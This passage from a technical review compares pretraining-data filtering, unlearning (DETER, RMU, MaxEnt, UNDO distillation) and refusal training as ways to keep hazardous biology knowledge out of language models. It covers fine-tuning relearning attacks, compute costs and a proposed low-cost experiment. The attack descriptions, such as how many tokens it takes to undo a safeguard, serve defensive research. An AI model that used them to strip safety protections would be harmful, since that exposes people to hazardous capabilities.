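Glarou and Jaggi also applied gradient ascent after pretraining to a 521-million-parameter model, using the same loss and forget documents, with an added term to preserve the model's other predictions. Undoing this took 1.06 times as many tokens as undoing filtering alone, compared with 13.53 times for DETER. So a simple unlearning method that achieved almost nothing after pretraining was quite effective when mixed into it.

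The gradient-ascent steps do not have to start at the beginning of pretraining. When they started 60% of the way through, undoing their effect on the 521-million-parameter model took 16 times as many tokens as for the filtered model, but biology loss was higher, at +1.02. Filtering loses much of its effect if it starts late, but in this experiment the text was filtered throughout and only the gradient-ascent steps started late.

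DETER also works best as an addition to filtering. In the smallest model, gradient ascent helped even without a filter, but reaching the same resistance reduced general ability more. DETER can also increase the harm from bad labels, which SGTM reduces, because if the classifier mistakes a biology paper for medicine, the model is trained against that paper. Glarou and Jaggi therefore chose a strict threshold for the forget set. In their test set, 94% of the documents above the threshold were medical, but the threshold caught only about half of all the medical documents.

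### Training a new model to imitate an unlearned one

In distillation, a student model learns to reproduce the next-word probabilities of a teacher model. Developers already use it to make smaller models that cost less to run. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) began by using distillation to test whether an unlearned model with perfect outputs would resist relearning.

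One experiment used a 100-million-parameter model trained on English and Korean, and a second model trained on English alone, which served as the reference for unlearning Korean. Two student models then learned to imitate the English-only model on text in both languages. One student started with the bilingual model's weights and the other with random weights, and both came to match the English-only model almost exactly.

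Lee and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on Korean. The student that started with random weights learned Korean about as fast as the English-only model, while the student that started as the bilingual model learned it much faster. They got the same result with a 300-million-parameter model that had to forget multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction.

This is strong evidence against unlearning methods that train only on a model's outputs. The student still contained knowledge of Korean, even though it imitated the reference model, which developers almost never have, and matched its outputs on both the forget set and the retain set. It would presumably have done very well on FADE, which compares whole distributions of answers.

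A developer without a reference model can use an unlearned model as the teacher. Lee and colleagues tried this with gradient difference, RMU and MaxEnt, which trains the model to spread its probability evenly over possible next words on forget-set text. They distilled each unlearned model into a student with random weights. The students relearned the forgotten material much more slowly than their teachers, and in some cases almost as slowly as a filtered model. For Korean, the relearning attack used about 8 million tokens and the best of ten learning rates.

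Distillation doesn't pass on the teacher's hidden knowledge because the student learns from the teacher's predictions and never receives its weights. After MaxEnt, for example, the teacher's weights may still contain a lot of knowledge of Korean, but its predictions on Korean text are close to uniform. The student starts from random weights, which contain no Korean, and learns to make the same uninformative predictions.

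Anything the teacher's outputs reveal can pass to the student. Suppose a teacher is supposed to forget that a company has a laboratory in Oslo. If it still gives Oslo a probability of 5% after "The company's laboratories are in", the student will learn to do the same. A teacher that has unlearned poorly therefore produces a worse student. In the arithmetic experiment, RMU left 6.8% accuracy on multiplication and division and only 62% on addition and subtraction, compared with 1.3% and 80% for MaxEnt. The student distilled from the RMU teacher was also less resistant to relearning than the one distilled from the MaxEnt teacher.

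### The compute and labels that distillation needs

Training a student from random weights takes about as long as pretraining. To reduce the cost, Lee and colleagues developed UNDO, which damages the unlearned model's weights and then repairs them by distillation. The student starts with the weights

θ_student = (1 − α)·θ_unlearned + α·β·N,

where N is random noise, β sets the size of the noise, and α sets how much of the old weights to replace. If α is 0, the student is just the unlearned model. If α and β are both 1, it is completely random. Training continues until the student recovers at least 95% of the teacher's performance on the retain set or has gone through the pretraining data once.

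A larger α made the model more resistant, but the model then took longer to repair. With α at 0.6, distillation needed about 35% of the pretraining data in the language experiment and 20% in the arithmetic one. Lee and colleagues report that at its strongest setting, UNDO was as resistant as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, while using 60% to 80% of the compute and needing labels for 0.01% of the pretraining data.

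The saving in compute is probably smaller than this. Lee and colleagues measured compute by counting training steps, but distillation also has to run the teacher on every batch. If the teacher is the same size as the student, this adds about a third to the compute for each step. The range would then be about 80% to 107%, so the saving could disappear. These figures also exclude the compute used to train the original model.

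A filter has to judge every document, but only a small fraction of them need labels to train it. O'Brien and colleagues trained their classifier on about one labelled document for every 2,000 in the corpus, or 0.05%. UNDO's 0.01% is lower, but the saving is much smaller than it would be if filtering required labelling every document.

Distillation may amount to a kind of filtering. If RMU mainly detects hazardous text and responds with noise, a student that imitates an RMU model learns noise on the text the detector flags and normal predictions on the rest. This is much like filtering the data with RMU's detector, including its mistakes. Distillation has a practical advantage, though, because the developer can test and improve the unlearned teacher before the long training run, whereas a developer who filters sees the full effect only after pretraining.

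UNDO's results on hazardous knowledge are weaker. Lee and colleagues applied it to Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, after unlearning WMDP biology or cybersecurity with RMU or MaxEnt. UNDO made both methods more resistant on both subjects, but it lowered MMLU scores by about 5 points on average. Other methods achieved a similar trade-off between resistance and MMLU score.

Lee and colleagues had to use a mild setting (α = 0.25) because Gemma did not recover from anything stronger. Its MMLU score fell from 55% to 37% at 0.35, and to 25%, the level of guessing, at 0.6. They attribute this to too little training. They distilled on 300 million tokens, or 0.015% of the 2 trillion that Google used to train the model. If Gemma needed the same share of its pretraining data as the Korean experiment did at 0.6, distillation would take about 700 billion tokens. A large developer could afford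 this, but nobody has shown that it would work.

### Whether these methods rescue unlearning

The two best-controlled comparisons suggest that whether unlearning lasts depends more on the history of the weights than on the model's final outputs. Lee and colleagues trained two student models to match the same outputs, and the one whose weights had once learned Korean recovered it quickly. Glarou and Jaggi applied the same loss to the same forget documents during and after pretraining, and only the unlearning done during pretraining lasted.

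SGTM fits this pattern because labelled hazardous text never changes the weights that the developer keeps. Maiwald and colleagues group this kind of method with filtering, as a way to prevent a capability rather than remove it later. SGTM is better seen as a more error-tolerant filter than as a successful form of unlearning.

A model can resist relearning material even if its weights once learned it. UNDO keeps part of the old weights and still adds some resistance. The combination of MLP breaking, CIR and MCU that Xiao and colleagues tested also resisted fine-tuning well on an already trained 8-billion-parameter model, although they did not compare it with a filtered model and used much less fine-tuning text than O'Brien and colleagues did.

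Training can also make missing knowledge harder to learn later. DETER models were harder to teach medicine than models trained without most of the medical text. This takes DETER further from the formal goal of unlearning, since a retrained reference model would learn medicine at the normal speed. A developer releasing open weights would probably value this added resistance if it lasted for more than 51 steps.

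Distillation offers the best case for keeping unlearning, particularly when a developer discovers a hazard after pretraining. If the developer already plans to distil a large model into a smaller one, unlearning first adds little to the cost. *Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, a later personal account by one of the researchers, also calls distillation an excellent opportunity for a safety intervention. The unlearning step then only has to produce clean outputs, which current methods do fairly well, and the student's new weights provide the resistance. But this protects only the student, so the developer would have to keep the original model private.

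## What each comparison costs, and why research favoured unlearning

A researcher can turn an existing model into an unlearned or refusal-trained one in under an hour on a single chip. Comparing a filtered model with an unfiltered one requires pretraining both. People often cite this difference in compute to explain why much more research has gone into unlearning than into filtering. The difference is easy to establish, but the evidence that it led researchers to favour unlearning is partly indirect.

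### From operations to dollars

The usual rule for the compute needed to train a language model is

C = 6PD,

where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. For each token, the model uses about 2 operations per parameter to make a prediction, and training uses about 4 more to work out how to adjust the weights. One of the *Deep Ignorance* models therefore needs

6 × (6.9 × 10⁹) × (5.5 × 10¹¹) ≈ 2.3 × 10²² operations.

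Glarou and Jaggi's largest model has 1.03 billion parameters and trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, so it needs

6 × (1.03 × 10⁹) × (2.06 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁰ operations.

That is about 180 times less compute. The smaller model has 6.7 times fewer parameters and was trained on 27 times fewer tokens, so most of the reduction comes from the shorter training.

Real runs take more operations than the rule predicts. EleutherAI measured 8.32PD rather than 6PD. The extra operations came mainly from its software repeating some calculations to save memory. Each of its H100 chips averaged 558 trillion operations per second, or about 400 trillion if only the 6PD operations are counted. Training one model took 15,632 chip-hours, or about five days on 128 chips.

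The other rows use that rate, except the RMU row, which uses the reported running time of 20 minutes. Prices are based on an assumed $4 per chip-hour. The refusal estimate is based on an assumed 20,000 preference pairs, as in Łucki and colleagues' experiment, with 200 tokens for each question and answer and two passes through the data. It uses 8 operations per parameter per token because DPO also runs the frozen original model.

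| Step | Operations | H100-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, 6.9B parameters, 550B tokens | 2.3 × 10²² | 15,600 | $63,000 |
| Pretraining, 1B parameters, 21B tokens | 1.3 × 10²⁰ | 87 | $350 |
| Refusal training (DPO), 7B parameters | 9 × 10¹⁷ | 0.6 | $2.50 |
| RMU, 7B parameters | under 5 × 10¹⁷ | 0.3 | $1.30 |

Small models often use chips less efficiently, so the 1B run might cost two or three times this estimate. Using cheaper chips would not change the estimate much. *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) puts the price of reserving eight A100 chips from Amazon for five years at about $650,000, or $1.85 per chip-hour. In the paper's tests, a 1B model took a little over twice as long on A100s as on H100s, so the bill would again be around $360.

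By these estimates, pretraining a model of similar size takes about 47,000 times as much chip time as RMU. *FAME* cites a 2024 finding by Yao and colleagues that unlearning can be over 100,000 times more efficient than retraining. These ratios depend heavily on how long the pretraining was. If unlearning a 1B model takes a seventh as long as unlearning a 7B one, the ratio for the small model in the table is below 2,000.

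Filtering also takes a larger share of chip time than of operations. EleutherAI's most thorough filter added 0.83% to the operations needed for training, but running it took about a day and a half on 80 H100s. That is 2,880 chip-hours, or 18% of the chip time for one training run, and costs about $11,500. Small classifiers probably leave much of a chip's capacity idle, and part of the job is a text search that doesn't need these chips. But a developer can filter a corpus once and then train several models on it.

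The whole project was expensive by academic standards. EleutherAI did all its pretraining under a $476,000 compute contract, enough for seven or eight full runs at $4 per chip-hour. It developed the filters on chips donated by the cloud company CoreWeave and ran the fine-tuning attacks on Isambard, a British research cluster.

### What academic researchers could afford

In April 2024, Khandelwal and colleagues asked 50 academic AI researchers at 35 institutions what hardware they could use for a single project. The typical respondent could use four chips for days at a time, and the better equipped could use them for weeks. Eighty-five percent had no budget for renting cloud computers. Between 70% and 80% used their chips for work such as fine-tuning, running models and training small ones, while 17% pretrained models with fewer than a billion parameters. The survey was small and spread through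 Twitter, Slack and word of mouth, so the percentages are rough.

An earlier survey had similar results. In *Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (2023), 62% of the 229 people who reported their chip access had access to fewer than eight chips. Some respondents worked in industry, and 15 people had access to about 86% of all the chips reported.

Pretraining one *Deep Ignorance* model on four H100s would take about 163 days, and a comparison needs at least two models. Almost no one in these surveys could have done this. A 1B model would take less than a day on the same four chips, or about two days on four A100s, which many academics could have done in principle.

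Khandelwal and colleagues argue that academics can pretrain more than they think. The open model Pythia-1B took three days to train on 64 chips. They estimate that four A100s could reproduce it in 18 days with well-chosen settings, compared with 41 days with default ones, so part of the barrier was knowing how to use the hardware.

### Whether budgets steered the field

Papers on unlearning often say that retraining is too expensive. Qiu and colleagues call it impractical for large models, Shankar and colleagues call it computationally infeasible, and *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) says that even partial retraining is prohibitively expensive for models with billions of parameters. But these claims are about retraining a finished model whenever somebody wants data removed, which a rich company would also want to avoid. They explain why unlearning would be useful, but don't show whether the researchers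 would have studied filtering with more chips.

Two papers give more general evidence that compute affects what people study, though neither discusses unlearning or filtering. *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (2019) warned that researchers without large-scale compute would be "constrained to focus on different problems". Khandelwal and colleagues write in their introduction that academic groups often opt out of controlled pretraining experiments, but this is not a result of their survey.

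Counting papers doesn't settle the matter either. Qiu and colleagues reviewed more than 180 unlearning papers published since 2021, but no one has counted filtering papers in the same way. Rathi and Radford say that filtering has been mostly neglected. They cite 13 works on filtering out toxicity and similar qualities, but only two close to their own on filtering out dangerous knowledge. The imbalance looks real, but comparing 180 papers with two greatly exaggerates it, because many unlearning papers are about privacy or copyright, where filtering often isn't an alternative.

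Rathi and Radford, who studied filtering, say they lacked the resources to study real dangerous capabilities. EleutherAI kept its training runs short to leave compute for filtering experiments. It also suggests that the field's past focus on post-training methods may partly explain why safeguards have been so easy to remove.

It is well documented that scarce compute limited filtering research. The scarcity plausibly also pushed researchers towards unlearning, but that is an inference.

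Limited academic budgets are probably not the whole explanation. Li and colleagues' WMDP datasets and questions cost more than $200,000, enough to pay for three pretraining runs like EleutherAI's, so at least one influential unlearning project was well funded. Academic budgets also can't explain why large companies, which had plenty of compute, published so few details about their own filtering.

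The available tests may have mattered as much as the chips. Rathi and Radford point out that existing benchmarks either require abilities that appear only in large models, as WMDP does, or focus on isolated facts. In their early experiments, even unfiltered models below 1.8 billion parameters did too poorly on the question sets to show whether filtering had worked. A 1B model pretrained in 2024 would probably have scored near chance on WMDP with or without filtering. Zephyr-7B was free to download and already scored well above chance, so an unlearning researcher could start measuring immediately.

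This suggests that many researchers could afford to pretrain a model, but few could afford to pretrain one good enough for the standard tests. That is also an inference, but it fits the evidence better than the idea that researchers could not afford pretraining at all.

### Reasons that have little to do with budgets

Unlearning began as a response to privacy law. *Unlearning in LLMs* describes an early method, SISA, that splits the training data into parts and confines each example's influence to one of them, so that a deletion request requires retraining on that part alone. A pretraining filter can't handle such requests because they arrive after training. Retraining even a 6.9B model, which is small by current standards, from scratch every week to honour them would cost about $3.3 million a year.

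People also need to change models that somebody else has trained. A hospital that adapts an open model has no control over its pretraining data. Even the original developer may be unable to retrain on filtered data because, as Yoon and colleagues note, the training pipeline or detailed records of the data may no longer be available. But the hospital can also use refusal training, so this is more an argument against relying on filtering than for unlearning.

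A stronger reason for favouring unlearning is that developers find some hazards only after pretraining, and even researchers who prefer to act during pretraining accept it. In *Pristine Models*, Sundara Rajan, Singh and colleagues (2026) trained image generators with a separate branch for restricted subjects, which the developer detaches after training, much as SGTM deletes the weights reserved for a hazardous topic. With ordinary models trained on all the data, a classifier recognised the restricted subject in 56% or 67% of the images meant to show it, depending on the design. With the branch detached, the figure was about zero. Sundara Rajan and colleagues still say that unlearning is necessary for concepts that developers identify only after pretraining.

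Finally, unlearning experiments are quick. One chip can complete about 70 RMU runs in a day, so a researcher can test and discard an idea within hours. Someone testing a new filter has to wait for a model to train, and may then discover, as Anthropic did with its best-scoring classifier, that the filter doesn't work. This difference would favour unlearning even if everyone had far more chips, because a student who can run a hundred experiments in a term is more likely to find something to publish.

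### What changed in 2025 and 2026

Several teams have since shown that a useful filtering comparison doesn't need a 6.9B model. Shilov and colleagues used models of 254 million parameters. Rathi and Radford trained models of up to 521 million parameters on two H200 chips, and their two largest models on eight. Rathi had support from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, and from Anthropic's fellowship programme.

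In their main experiment, they trained four series of models at six sizes each, one series without filtering and three with different filters. At 20 tokens per parameter, training all 24 models would take about 2.3 × 10²¹ operations, a tenth of what the rule gives for one *Deep Ignorance* model. At the rate in the table, that would cost about $6,000. The full project cost more, because they also trained many models to test their classifiers. They say the work would have taken about ten times as long without a colleague's compute support, so this was still not an ordinary student project.

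Glarou and Jaggi, of the Swiss university EPFL, came closer to one. They used a single chip for their smallest models, two for the middle sizes and five A100s for the largest, all within the range that Khandelwal and colleagues found in academia.

Experiments of this size can compare methods under the same conditions and show whether the gap between them grows across the model sizes tested. They also take little enough compute to repeat from different random starting points. But they can't show that a trend continues in much larger models, or that results for medicine carry over to hazardous subjects. Glarou and Jaggi acknowledge both limits.

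Labelling is a less obvious problem. Rathi and Radford used Claude Sonnet 4 to help label text for much weaker models. They point out that it becomes harder to find a labeller so much stronger than the model being trained as models grow, and a company training the strongest model in the world has no stronger one to label its data. Small studies may therefore make accurate filtering look easier than it would be for that company.

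Other researchers can now avoid pretraining, because EleutherAI released its filtered and unfiltered 6.9B models and suggested using them to study unlearning. Anyone can apply RMU to the unfiltered model for a few dollars and compare the result with a model that never saw most of the hazardous text. As a precaution, EleutherAI did not release the dataset of text it had filtered.

Kale and Harris used even less compute to get a reference model for their benchmark of harmful and harmless uses of the same concepts. They fine-tuned it on only the harmless half. They also tested unlearned models and a model trained on the harmless half plus harmful prompts with short refusals, so their experiment covers all three measures without any pretraining. However, the models learned the harmful answers by fine-tuning, and such knowledge may be easier to remove, as with Deeb and Roger's invented birthdays.

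### The least expensive three-way comparison

For knowledge from pretraining, the cheapest design that includes all three measures would use EleutherAI's released models. Neither the filtered nor the unfiltered model can hold a conversation, so both would first need the same chat training, on text screened for hazardous biology. The experiment would then have four arms:

| Arm | Starting model | Treatment after chat training |
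|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | Unfiltered | None |
| Filtering | Weakly filtered | None |
| Unlearning | Unfiltered | RMU |
| Refusal training | Unfiltered | DPO towards refusals on hazardous biology |

The filtered model also serves as the reference for the relearning tests. A fifth arm, the filtered model with refusal training, would be worth adding because a developer who filters pretraining data would probably also train the model to refuse.

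If the researchers use WMDP's biology forget set for RMU and write the refusal questions from it, all three safeguards will use nearly the same definition of hazardous material, because EleutherAI built its filter from the same papers. The researchers can also match the chat training, the number of settings tried for RMU and DPO, the attack on each model, and the loss of general ability, for example by accepting only settings that lower the score on MMLU's non-biology questions by at most one point. They can't match the amount of text, because the filter removed tens of millions of documents and the forget set has 24,453.

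Chat training both models on 460,000 conversations, the number Rathi and Radford used, would cost about $50 if each conversation has 500 tokens. Trying 30 settings each for RMU and DPO would cost about $115. The attacks would cost the most. Maiwald and colleagues estimate $50 per run, and trying five learning rates on each of the four models, plus two repeats at each model's best rate, would take 28 runs and cost $1,400. The total is about $1,600, compared with about $126,000 to pretrain the two models again.

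Before any attack, the researchers should report scores on the robust and fill-in versions of WMDP biology, and on MMLU with virology and medical genetics shown separately. They should also have the models write answers, and report how often each one refuses hazardous questions, refuses harmless ones, and gives correct hazardous information after a jailbreak. For the fine-tuning attacks, they should report the same hazardous-knowledge scores after training on fixed amounts of text, from 100,000 to 300 million tokens, and how many tokens each model needs to match the unprotected one. They should run a separate attack with harmless text.

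One serious drawback of the released models is the small knowledge gap between them, about nine points on the robust questions. With 868 questions, the difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 2.3 points, so the test could only just detect that a model had regained half of the gap. Comparing the models question by question would help. Reporting the average probability the model assigns to the correct answers, as Glarou and Jaggi do, would also help, because it can reveal changes too small to alter which option the model picks.

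The experiment also uses only one pretrained model of each kind, so it can't measure how much the results would vary by chance between pretraining runs. For about $2,100 more, the researchers could pretrain three pairs of 1B models, with medicine filtered out of the training data for one model in each pair, and repeat the comparison using the probability of correct medical answers.
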